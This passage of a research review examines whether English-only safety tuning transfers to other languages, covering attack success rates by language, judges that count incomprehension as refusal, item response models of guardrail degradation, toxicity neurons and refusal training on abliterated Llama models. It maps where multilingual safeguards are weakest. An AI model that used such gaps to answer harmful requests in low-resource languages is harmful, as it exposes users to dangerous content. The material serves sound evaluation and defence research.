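$R$ is undefined in this experiment because the starting ASR was zero, and the refusal rate stayed at 100% after every kind of tuning. All the tuning used Hausa data, so the study doesn't test English-only tuning. Training on 10,000 good answers raised the share of refusals rated high or medium quality to 45%. Adding DPO made 94% to 95% of refusals low quality again, while reducing wrongful refusals of harmless prompts from 24.5% to 11.0%. The study presents this as more precise refusal. But the DPO versions were close to the untuned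 model on every measure, so DPO may instead have undone much of the earlier training.

Anyanwu and colleagues did not count the same kind of failure as refusal. Two native speakers per language scored a sample of 2,160 answers for harm, helpfulness and comprehension. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had an ASR of 1% in Yoruba, against 13% in English, but it refused only 1% of the Yoruba prompts and understood only 8%. The judge in the Hausa study would probably have labelled most of these answers safe, and so counted them as refusals. Nearly the same behaviour can therefore lead to a refusal rate of 100% in one paper and 1% in another.

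Comprehension scores also help identify real successes and failures. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% of the Yoruba prompts and refused 55%, with an ASR of 6%, so incomprehension can't explain most of its low ASR. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini understood 72%, but its refusals fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba and its ASR rose from 18% to 41%, so it failed to refuse requests that it mostly understood.

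These scores aren't fully reliable either. The annotators judged that GPT-4o mini understood only half of the English prompts, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of them, so the annotators probably counted its short stock refusals as failures to understand.

Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) call unhelpful answers of this kind "incidental non-assistance" in *AFRIGUARD*. Their judge scored risk handling and language quality separately, each out of 100, so gibberish did not automatically count as safe. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.0 for risk handling and 74.1 for language quality in English, but 32.2 and 8.4 on the same prompts in ten African languages. OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 and 99.0 in English, and 96.7 and 86.2 in the African languages. Incomprehension is thus a much greater problem in tests of small or old models, which most controlled tuning experiments use.

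### An audit of non-harmful answers

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) offer the most detailed breakdown of apparent safety. They gave ten models harmful requests, each with a link to a relevant web page and a tool for fetching it. GPT-4o labelled the final answers harmful or not. An automated audit then sorted samples of the non-harmful answers into genuine refusals, language deflections (declining because of the language) and unusable output, such as generic, mistaken or incoherent text.

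In one version of the test, the request was in English, but the models had to answer in the language of the page. For four small models (3 to 14 billion parameters), 40.0% of the non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi were genuine refusals, and 51.5% were deflections or unusable. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were genuine refusals, and 79.2% were deflections or unusable. Some generic answers could be deliberate evasions, and not counting them as failures lowers the Chinese and Hindi figure from 51.5% to 34.5%. Genuine refusals made up 70% to 91% of the non-harmful answers from the larger open models and the closed models, depending on the language.

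Another version translated the request instead. The small models gave harmful answers 64.3% of the time in English and 52.7% on average across Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The drop reflects a rise in unusable answers, from 8.2% to 22.0% of all answers, while genuine refusals stayed at about 25%.

Nawal and colleagues also asked the models, without the tool, to summarise each request in English. The small models identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the four other languages. Setting aside requests for copyrighted text, the harm rate on requests the models understood was 67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages. On requests they didn't understand in the other language, it fell from 63.8% to 53.7%. This is strong evidence that the apparent improvement came from failing to understand the requests, though nobody checked the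 audit's categories against human labels, and the summaries came from separate runs.

The small models replied in English to 71% of Igbo and Swahili requests after fetching a page, perhaps partly because the page was also in English. An English refusal still withholds the harmful content, so it should count as a refusal. Evaluators should therefore separately measure response-language consistency, the share of answers in the language of the question, before and after tuning, especially since English-only tuning can reduce it.

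Even competent refusals can look different across languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of two older open models by government AI safety institutes and similar bodies. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct rejection because it would be impolite, so a search for phrases such as "I cannot help" could miss them. In some languages, including Malay and Swahili, the models gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions. During the project, the institutes added an "N.A." label to capture edge cases better.

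### Test sets and judges

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a test set of 315 English prompts, most of them from Anthropic's red-teaming data. Native speakers translated the prompts into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Answers were labelled "safe", "unsafe" or, if they were irrelevant or incoherent, "invalid". The ChatGPT model of the time gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of the English prompts and to an average of 14.92% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. These rates include invalid answers in the total, so failures to understand would have made the rate in those three languages look lower.

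XSafety, from *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. Thirteen of its 14 categories come from a Chinese dataset and one comes from an English dataset. Wang, Tu and colleagues translated the prompts by machine, and professional translators proofread the translations twice. Neither test set includes Basque, Finnish or Turkish.

Both projects translated the answers into English and then used a language model to judge them. Human checkers found that ChatGPT judged 88.5% of 1,400 XSafety cases correctly. Wang and colleagues also examined 100 answers on which ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4 disagreed. GPT-4 was wrong about 76 of them, and 70 of those errors were safe answers it had called unsafe.

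Newer judges also make mistakes, more in some languages than in others. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, native speakers gave exactly the same score as GPT-4o for 85% of English answers, 81% of Chinese answers and 78% of Hindi answers. The study had no native speakers to check the labels for Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. In the Hausa study, Gemini rated an answer as high quality and helpful even though it described *dahu* as an animal-care organisation. A forced-choice test, such as one used for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), avoids judging free text, but a model that doesn't understand the question can still pick the right option by chance.

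### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used item response theory to try to separate these causes. This statistical method from educational testing estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In the paper, the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct.

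They tested 16 commercial models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek), most of them at four settings for randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered the MultiJail prompts ten times in each of the ten languages, for about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 judged them, and the analysis treated invalid answers (0.7% of the total) as missing rather than safe. The probability of a safe answer is

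$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[(\theta + \delta) - (\beta + \gamma + \tau)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The table explains the terms, with values for a prompt that asks which country "we" could attack with nuclear weapons. The Bengali $\tau$ is the published estimate, rounded, and the other values are invented.

| Term | Meaning | English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
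| $\theta$ | the model's safety in English | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $\delta$ | how much safer or less safe this model is in this language | 0 | −0.2 |
| $\beta$ | how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| $\gamma$ | the language's added difficulty for all prompts and models | 0 | 0.3 |
| $\tau$ | this prompt's added difficulty in this language | 0 | 1.33 |
| $\alpha$ | how sharply the prompt separates safer from less safe models | 1 | 1 |

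In English, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 1.0 − (−1.0) = 2.0, so the probability of a safe answer is 88%. In Bengali, it is (1.0 − 0.2) − (−1.0 + 0.3 + 1.33) = 0.17, so the probability is 54%. Without $\tau$, the Bengali figure would be 82%. The general handicaps of the model and the language lower the probability by about 6 points, and the gap specific to this prompt lowers it by another 28. With an $\alpha$ of 2, the same gap would have a larger effect, and the probability would fall from 98% in English to 58% in Bengali.

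The value of $\tau$ measures this gap but doesn't explain it. In this case, a native speaker found that the Bengali translation was about letting a country build nuclear weapons, not attacking a country.

The data alone can't determine all the terms, because adding 1 to $\gamma$ for Bengali and subtracting 1 from $\tau$ for every Bengali prompt would leave every prediction unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the language terms to zero for English, picked as anchors 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike in all languages, and assumed most values of $\tau$ are close to zero. In simulations, this procedure worked well when gaps were rare or went in both directions. When half of the prompts were harder in the other languages and none were easier, 60% of the chosen anchors had gaps, which is worse than picking at random. That could be a problem for a language in which a model is weak.

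### What the 61 configurations showed

Surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations gave the most unsafe answers in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all 4 DeepSeek configurations and 2 of the 5 Claude configurations. Settings of the same model behave alike, so counting one setting per model is fairer. By that count, English was worst for 6 of 16 models. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

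A failure to understand doesn't explain Grok's result. An automated check found signs of misunderstanding in about 4% of Grok's Javanese answers and under 2% of its Swahili and Bengali ones, and correcting for this changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point. English was also worst for 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety. Most of that test set comes from Chinese, so the result is less likely to depend on prompts originally written in English.

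The added gap was most widespread in Javanese, where 44% of the non-anchor prompts were harder to handle safely than in English because of their own $\tau$, even after allowing for the language's general effect. The share was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the seven other languages, including Korean, whose grammar is far from that of English. Part of the Javanese figure may be noise, since three judge models agreed least often in Javanese. But across all prompts, disagreement between judges was only weakly correlated with the size of $\tau$ (about 0.1).

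Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, but severe mistranslations produced some of the largest values. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali as poor or unintelligible. One Bengali translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and its $\tau$ was 8.2, compared with a typical size of about 0.5. Native speakers also saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme $\tau$ values. Examples included references to the FBI and to US Social Security numbers.

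A single bad prompt can distort a study's conclusions. Zhang and colleagues report that large gaps cluster in physical crimes, with theft at the top. But 7 of the study's 15 largest gaps come from the hot-wiring prompt in seven languages. Without those seven, the average $\tau$ for theft among the 100 largest gaps drops from 4.02 to about 2.1, lower than for most other categories.

The estimates also give little information about languages outside the test. When the researchers hid one language and predicted its results from the others, the formula ranked safe answers above unsafe ones fairly well, with an area under the curve of 0.875 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But leaving out $\tau$ gave exactly the same score, because nothing in the other languages shows which prompts will fail in a new one. Finding those prompts in an untested language such as Basque would require running the test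 there.

All the models in the study are closed, and their developers don't disclose the tuning data, so a high $\delta$ in Swahili needn't mean that English safety training transferred well. The MultiJail prompts were written in English, so they may also miss harms that matter more to speakers of other languages.

With open models, the same formula could measure leakage better. Researchers could enter the versions before and after English-only tuning as two test-takers, so that the terms for the prompt and the language cancel out. The effect in English is then the change in $\theta$, the effect in Basque is the change in $\theta + \delta$, and leakage is the amount by which $\delta$ falls. In the invented case where tuning lowers the log-odds of harm by 2 in both languages, this measure correctly gives zero instead of 0.12. Researchers would still need to label answers that show no understanding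 separately, because otherwise a model that produced only gibberish in Hausa would count as perfectly safe.

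## Toxicity and helpfulness after English-only tuning

English-only tuning succeeds most clearly at avoiding toxic text. Li and colleagues ran the first controlled test in 2024. They used DPO to tune six models on their 24,576 English pairs and gave each model about 1,000 hostile or suggestive openings in each of 17 languages, including English. The model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens for every opening. Perspective API, an online scorer, rated each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1, and scores above 0.5 counted as toxic.

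The toxicity figures in the table are the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic, averaged over the languages. This is a strict measure. If each continuation independently had a 2.5% chance of being toxic, the model would score about 47%.

| Model | Parameters | Toxic before | Toxic after | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.825 → 0.807 |
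| BLOOM | 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.816 → 0.819 |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.810 → 0.812 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.801 → 0.756 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.803 → 0.743 |
| Aya-23 | 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.781 → 0.660 |

The four larger models improved less, probably because of the training method. Li and colleagues adjusted all the weights of the two smaller models, but in the larger four they trained only adapters, which are small added matrices with under 2% of the parameters. The smaller BLOOM also stayed more toxic when they trained it with adapters than when they adjusted all its weights.

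The tuning somewhat reduced fluency and diversity. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a separate language model predicts the text, rose by between 13% and 37%. Higher perplexity suggests less fluent writing, but part of the rise is harmless because about 40% of the openings contain toxic words, and a polite continuation of an insult is naturally hard to predict. The last column shows how varied each model's continuations are. Variety hardly changed in the BLOOM models but fell noticeably in Aya-23.

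In one example that counts as a success, the prompt is a threat to kill gay people. Before tuning, mGPT continued the Spanish version with an insult. After tuning, it continued in the style of a news report in which the president confirms the deaths of "the young people".

Li and colleagues also checked whether tuning had damaged the larger BLOOM model's general abilities in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. Its scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 0.7 points. This is only mildly reassuring, because the model's scores on one of the tests, MMLU, had little room to fall: they were 27% to 29%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

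The test used Perspective API to score toxicity, so it could cover only the languages the API supports, which exclude Basque, Finnish and Turkish. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after December 31, 2026, which will prevent exact replication.

### Neurons that respond to toxicity in many languages

To explain why English pairs reduced toxicity in other languages, Li and colleagues studied the neurons of mGPT. In each layer of the model, a block called the MLP takes the current internal representation of the text, $x$, and adds something to it:

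$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j\, v_j, \qquad a_j = f(k_j \cdot x)$$

Each neuron $j$ has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The key detects a pattern in $x$. If $x$ points in a similar direction to $k_j$, then $k_j \cdot x$ is large and the function $f$ turns it into a large activation $a_j$. The value vector, scaled by $a_j$, then makes certain next tokens more likely.

Suppose that a neuron's value vector promotes obscene words in every language, and that hostile openings produce an activation of 3.0 in English, 2.7 in Spanish and 0.5 in Korean (invented numbers). Training that silences this neuron in English will also remove a strong push towards obscenity in Spanish but only a weak one in Korean, where any toxicity from other neurons will remain. The account therefore requires both the patterns that keys detect and the words that values promote to be multilingual.

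Li and colleagues searched for such neurons using only English data. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal representation as input, to separate toxic from harmless English comments. It classified 94.3% of held-out comments correctly, but about 90% of the comments were harmless, so labeling every comment harmless would have been nearly as accurate. They then took the 100 value vectors most similar to the probe's direction and kept those whose neurons were active while mGPT continued toxic English openings. This left 36 of the model's 196,608 neurons.

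Many of the 36 value vectors promote related words in several languages. One, for example, promotes words for sex in English, Malay, Russian and Arabic. Others are harder to interpret, and more than a third of the 36 have no toxic theme that Li and colleagues could identify. English-only DPO lowered the average activation of the 36 neurons in all 17 languages.

They also changed the neurons' activations directly, without tuning. Lowering all 36 reduced average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising the activations of four neurons associated with sexual content made mGPT complete the harmless opening "I want to" with obscenities in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

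These interventions show that a few neurons can control toxicity in many languages, but not that DPO works mainly through them, because the experimenters chose how much to change their activations. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), which re-examined the English-language work behind this account, tested this more directly by giving only the toxic neurons their post-DPO activations and leaving the rest of each model as it was before DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. It defined toxic neurons somewhat differently, but the result suggests that most of DPO's effect comes from changes elsewhere in the network. Those changes must also work across languages to some extent, since toxicity fell in all of them, but the 36 neurons don't explain how.

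### Where toxicity fell least

To predict where English tuning would work best, Li and colleagues used bilingual sentence retrieval to measure how closely a model's representations of other languages match those of English. They recorded how mGPT represented 200 toxic openings in English and in another language. For each opening in the other language, they found the English opening with the most similar representation. Retrieval accuracy is how often that opening was the correct translation, averaged over the model's layers.

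Toxicity, measured by the score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations, fell more in languages with higher retrieval accuracy. The correlation was 0.73 in mGPT, 0.59 in the smaller BLOOM, 0.66 in the larger BLOOM and 0.78 in Llama 2. With so few languages, these estimates are imprecise, and a correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Still, the pattern appeared in all four models. Retrieval accuracy also has a practical advantage over typological distance, because it measures how a particular model handles a language, and developers can calculate it before tuning.

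Retrieval doesn't explain why a language is poorly aligned with English, though. In mGPT, toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish, Dutch and Swedish, which are related to English and share its alphabet and much of its vocabulary. It fell least in Hindi, Korean, Czech and Arabic. These four are less similar to English, but mGPT also had the least pretraining text for them, so either fact could explain the result.

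Czech is a reason to think the amount of training text matters more than distance from English. Like English, it is Indo-European, uses the Latin alphabet and usually puts the object after the verb. Its rich case system could still be the obstacle, but Russian has a similar one and was not among the bottom four, and mGPT was trained on more Russian text. This compares only two languages, so it is only suggestive. A better test would repeat the experiment with a model trained on plenty of Korean.

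The success with toxicity may also depend on the method. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers many techniques besides DPO, including data filtering and separate guardrail models. It concludes that methods that work in English routinely underperform in low-resource and morphologically rich languages, and warns that they can suppress legitimate dialect, mixed-language text and expressions of identity. Toxicity scores don't measure this suppression, and Li and colleagues didn't analyse how well their tuning handled culture-specific toxicity.

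### Helpful answers after English-only DPO

*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest before-and-after figures for helpfulness. The study started with a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had tuned on open data, so its training history is known. That model had received instruction tuning and then DPO on about 60,000 English pairs from UltraFeedback.

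GPT-4 judged the Llama model's answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model. The table gives the share of comparisons that the Llama model won, corrected for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Language | Before English DPO | After English DPO | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.0% | 17.2% | +0.74 |
| Spanish | 6.3% | 11.3% | +0.63 |
| French | 4.7% | 11.6% | +0.97 |
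| German | 3.7% | 10.2% | +1.08 |
| Russian | 4.0% | 11.1% | +1.10 |

English gained most in percentage points, but it also started higher. The last column, calculated from the published rates, adjusts for this. By that measure, French, German and Russian improved at least as much as English, so there is no sign of leakage in those three. Russian improved as much as any of the languages, although it is the least similar to English of the three, with a different script and many word endings.

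Transfer was somewhat weaker on TruthfulQA, a test with fixed answers that asks a model to choose true statements over common misconceptions. After English-only DPO, the score on its single-answer version rose by 8.0 points in English and by 4.3 to 5.8 points in the other four languages. Each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the gap between English and the other languages may partly be noise. The results showed no sign of the harm to question answering in other languages that earlier work had reported.

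In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested English-only DPO on EuroLLM-9B, a newer instruct model that had less room for improvement because it had already gone through post-training. They had it write 64 answers to each of about 20,000 English prompts and used a reward model to pick the preferred and rejected answers. They then compared tuning on these English pairs with tuning on pairs built the same way in each target language. The scores are averages over tests of reading, knowledge and language understanding, on which the untuned model scored between 47 and 68 points.

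| Language | Change with English pairs | Change with target-language pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| German | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Spanish | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| French | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Dutch | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Italian | −0.7 | +3.6 |

English preference pairs helped in four languages and made almost no difference in Dutch. Only Italian declined noticeably, and its average comes from just three test sets. In another run, mismatching the languages of prompts and preferred answers raised the Italian score by 7.3 points while lowering most others, so the Italian figures are probably unreliable. Instruction tuning on the original English examples was riskier than DPO and lowered scores in five of the six languages.

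All these languages are Indo-European and have large amounts of training text. The results show that helpfulness can carry over from English pairs, but they provide little information about Basque or Turkish.

### English reward models in other languages

Developers can also use English preferences less directly, by training a reward model on English judgments and having it score answers in another language. This tests whether preferences learned in English apply to other languages, and researchers have tried it on more distant ones. It isn't strictly English-only tuning, though, because the language model learns from, or selects among, answers in the target language.

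Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, studied summarization in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. For each language, they trained one model to write summaries and a reward model to predict human ratings of summaries. They then paired every summary-writing model with every reward model. In the simplest procedure, the first model wrote 64 summaries of a text and the reward model picked the best. Google's PaLM 2 model compared that summary with one written without a reward model, so a win rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

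The English reward model gave a win rate of 67.2% in Turkish, compared with 60.4% for the native Turkish reward model. Its win rate in English was 55.5%. It also did better than the target language's own reward model in all five other languages, by between 3.7 points in Spanish and 7.1 points in Russian.

That advantage over a Turkish reward model is surprising, because the English one was worse at predicting human ratings of Turkish summaries (66.5% correct, against 73.2%). Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward model picks up accidental preferences for certain words in its own language, which a summarizer in the same language can exploit. A simpler possible explanation is that the English reward model was trained on nearly twice as many ratings. The advantage also depends on the judge. When GPT-4 judged the summaries instead of PaLM 2, the Turkish win rates were 67.0% with the English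 reward model and 66.6% with the Turkish one. People judged only the English and Spanish summaries.

The method still needed some good Turkish data. When Wu and colleagues replaced the Turkish examples used to train the summarizer with English examples machine-translated into Turkish, the win rate of the English reward model fell from 67.2% to 47.1%. The translated examples differed from the originals in style as well as quality. When they instead translated the original Turkish examples into English and back, which preserved their style, the win rate was 61.7%.

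They also tested whether any language features predict transfer. For each of 123 features in the WALS database, they compared pairs of languages that share a value with pairs that don't. No feature had a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. With only six languages, this could easily miss a real effect, but Turkish, which is agglutinative and verb-final, was clearly not a hard case for this method. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) reached a similarly favourable conclusion, describing English preference data as a "lingua franca" for training reward models.

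### A reward hidden in the tuned model

Yang and colleagues used the model tuned with English-only DPO to score answers in other languages, instead of training a separate reward model. The derivation of DPO shows that a tuned model already contains a reward, which is $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log-probability from tuning. They checked the model's choices against GPT-4o's on 100 pairs per language.

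When the request and the answers were in English, the two agreed on 71% of pairs. When both were in Spanish, Russian, German or French, they agreed on only 54% to 57%, and with 100 pairs none of these rates is clearly better than guessing. The win rates show that the tuned model gave better answers in these languages, but the preferences it had learned from English pairs were barely useful for ranking answers in them. This may be because broad habits, such as giving fuller answers, carried over better than finer judgments of quality. The model's answers nearly doubled in length after DPO, although the win rates in the table above are adjusted for length.

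Keeping the request in English and adding an instruction to answer in the other language raised agreement with GPT-4o to 61–69%. Translating the answers into English instead reduced agreement to 46–48%, perhaps because translation distorted them.

Yang and colleagues used these scores to create new training data. The model generated ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts in every language, and they paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt for further DPO. After two rounds, they repeated the experiment with English, Bengali, Swahili and Thai. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo for the three non-English languages, with length-corrected rates in brackets.

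| Language | After English DPO only | After one further round | After two further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 14.2% (10.3%) | 27.8% (21.5%) | 29.6% (23.2%) |
| Bengali | 4.4% (3.0%) | 10.2% (5.9%) | 14.1% (7.9%) |
| Swahili | 3.4% (2.6%) | 5.0% (2.8%) | 6.3% (3.2%) |

Thai's length-corrected win rate was already slightly higher than German's before the extra rounds, although Thai is unrelated to English and has its own script. This may be partly because GPT-4 Turbo was an easier opponent in Thai. Swahili hardly improved over those rounds once scores were corrected for the judge's preference for length. Unlike Thai, Swahili is agglutinative, but it probably also has little training text, so either could explain the result, as with Korean in mGPT. There are no scores from before the original English DPO, so the figures don't show how much it helped in these three languages.

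### Which languages failed to gain

The main experiment in *CROCO* used a more recent reward model, trained on English preferences but built on the multilingual model Qwen3-8B. Zhang and colleagues translated their prompts into six languages, had each language model generate 64 answers per prompt, and took the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one. They chose an answer scoring about two standard deviations below the average as the rejected one, because this had worked better than taking the worst answer in earlier work in English.

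They argue that an English reward model should be enough because DPO needs only the order of two answers. If the reward model scores every Danish answer one point too low, the order of any two Danish answers stays the same. By the same reasoning, a mistake in the translated prompt does limited harm because both answers respond to the same faulty request.

Training on all seven languages together gave small improvements in most of them. On tests of reading, knowledge and language understanding, EuroLLM-9B gained 0.3 to 1.2 points in Danish, German, English, Spanish and French, didn't change in Dutch, and lost 1.3 points in Italian. The smaller, 3-billion-parameter Aya model gained in Danish, English, Italian and Dutch but lost up to 0.5 points in German, Spanish and French. Every language gained in at least one model, which suggests that the failures to gain were mostly noise or depended on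 the model. None of the languages that didn't gain in one of the models is an isolate or has word structure as rich as that of Finnish or Turkish.

Open-ended requests gave more favourable results. With a Qwen model as judge, both tuned models beat their untuned versions in all seven languages, winning between 53.8% and 66.3% of comparisons. With Mistral's Magistral as judge, EuroLLM-9B still won in all seven, but the Aya model fell slightly below 50% in Danish and English. The choice of judge therefore affected the result more than the language's distance from English.

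EuroLLM-9B also improved in the study's four languages with less text (Galician, Irish, Welsh and Maltese) after separate training on answers in each. Maltese is the most informative case because it is the only language in the study outside the Indo-European family. It is Semitic, and many of its words change their internal vowels as well as their endings. The improvement in Maltese shows that an English-trained reward model can be useful for a language with quite different word structure, provided that the language model is trained on answers in that language.

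Zhang and colleagues leave typologically distant languages and non-Latin scripts as an open question. The other experiments on toxicity and helpfulness address only part of this question. None included Basque or Finnish. Only the toxicity experiment tested an agglutinative language before and after English-only DPO, and Korean was among the languages that improved least in that experiment.

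## Refusal after English-only tuning, and after adding other languages

The first studies of refusal had less encouraging results than the studies of toxicity. Wang and colleagues (2023) found that four models were much less safe outside English, with the worst results in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated harmful requests into 18 languages and gave them to GPT-4. Leaving out irrelevant answers, they counted 0% to 2% as harmful in nine high-resource languages and 25% to 38% in nine low-resource ones.

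This split followed the amount of text in each language more closely than ancestry or grammar. Turkish is agglutinative and unrelated to English, but Shen and colleagues classed it as high-resource, and its rate was 1%. Urdu is Indo-European, like English, but its rate was 27%.

Shen and colleagues then tried to close the gap by training the Llama 2 7B base model on preference data translated into ten languages, five high-resource and five low-resource. Reinforcement learning with a multilingual reward model lowered the harmful rate from 77.4% to 66.0% in the high-resource languages, but only from 80.4% to 78.0% in the low-resource ones. Supervised training on good answers lowered the rates more, to 57.4% and 70.6%. The low-resource languages lagged even though the training data included them, so Shen and colleagues concluded that pretraining was the bottleneck.

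However, Llama 2 was a poor model for testing this because it rarely gave relevant responses. In the low-resource languages, about 25% of the base model's responses were relevant, compared with about 37% for Meta's own chat version. Of those relevant responses, 80.4% and 57.0% respectively were harmful, which suggests that about 20% of all requests got a harmful response before Meta's tuning and 21% after it. The harmful rate fell mostly because relevant refusals increased.

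### English-only DPO in twelve European languages

In 2026, Krasnodębska and colleagues ran the most complete test of English-only refusal training, using a dataset they call RefusEU. Language models wrote harmful requests directly in each of 12 languages, covering 14 categories of harm and 10 styles, such as role play or an appeal to authority. Llama-3.1-70B wrote the refusals, and an abliterated copy wrote the rejected answers.

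They used DPO to tune abliterated 8B and 70B Llama models, whose refusals had been largely disabled. The English-only run used 2,889 preference pairs, and the "balanced" run used the same number in each of the 12 languages, 34,668 in all. The test set has 1,400 requests per language. Two safety classifiers judged each answer, and GPT-4o mini decided the cases where they disagreed. The table gives the ASR in percent.

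| Language | 8B before | 8B English-only | 8B balanced | 70B before | 70B English-only | 70B balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 81.1 | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| Spanish | 73.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| French | 49.7 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 55.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Polish | 79.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 88.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Czech | 58.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 70.1 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Slovak | 62.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 72.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 |
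| Slovenian | 58.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 73.3 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Lithuanian | 41.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 50.4 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Latvian | 53.9 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 57.3 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Average of all 12 | 59.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 67.9 | 5.1 | 0.5 |

Tuning on English pairs alone removed most of the harmful answers in every language. The largest gap was in the 70B model, where English-only tuning reduced the ASR by 99.9% in English but by 73.0% in Slovenian, a leakage of 0.27, or 27 percentage points. Leakage was 0.19 in Slovak, 0.16 in Lithuanian and 0.13 in Latvian, but only 0.05 in Czech and 0.02 in Polish.

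These differences don't follow grammatical distance. Czech and Slovak are similar enough for their speakers to understand each other, yet after English-only tuning the 70B model's ASR was four times as high in Slovak as in Czech. The gap also varies between models. In the 8B model, leakage in Slovenian was only 0.02, and the largest value was 0.10, in Latvian.

### English-only against balanced training

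Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only tuning is not enough for safety across languages. Their 70B results support this, since balanced training reduced the average ASR to 0.5% and the Slovenian ASR to 1.5%.

In the 8B model, balanced training data showed no advantage over English-only data on any of the three test sets. The researchers write that balanced data gave the lowest ASR in both models, but the 8B average was 2.5% after English-only training and 3.5% after balanced training. It was lowest, at 2.1%, after training on the 11 other languages without English. On RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity test, the 8B average was 1.0% after English-only training and 2.2% after balanced training. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, it was 3.0% after both.

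Both kinds of training reduced the 8B model's response-language consistency, the share of answers written in the language of the request. It fell from 91.4% before tuning to 68.8% after English-only training and 68.4% after balanced training. English-only training did more damage in the six languages classed as low-resource (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian), where consistency was 47.3%, compared with 70.3% after balanced training. In the six high-resource languages, consistency was 87.2% after English-only training and 66.7% after balanced training. The most extreme cases were Slovak after English-only training (23.4%) and French after balanced training (22.3%).

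The 8B model may have had a low ASR because it often switched to English and gave the refusal it had just learned. On Slovenian prompts, it answered in Slovenian only 43.7% of the time and had an ASR of 2.1%. The 70B model almost always answered in Slovenian, and its ASR was 19.8%. But switching can't be the whole explanation, because the 8B model answered Spanish and Portuguese prompts in the right language over 99% of the time and still had an ASR below 0.5% in both. Separate ASRs for answers in the right and wrong language would help show how much switching contributed.

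A model can also reach a low ASR by refusing everything, and all the preferred answers in RefusEU are refusals. The 8B model's average on Global MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, stayed at 52.4% after English-only training, so it kept its general knowledge. But the test is multiple-choice and doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### The transfer matrix

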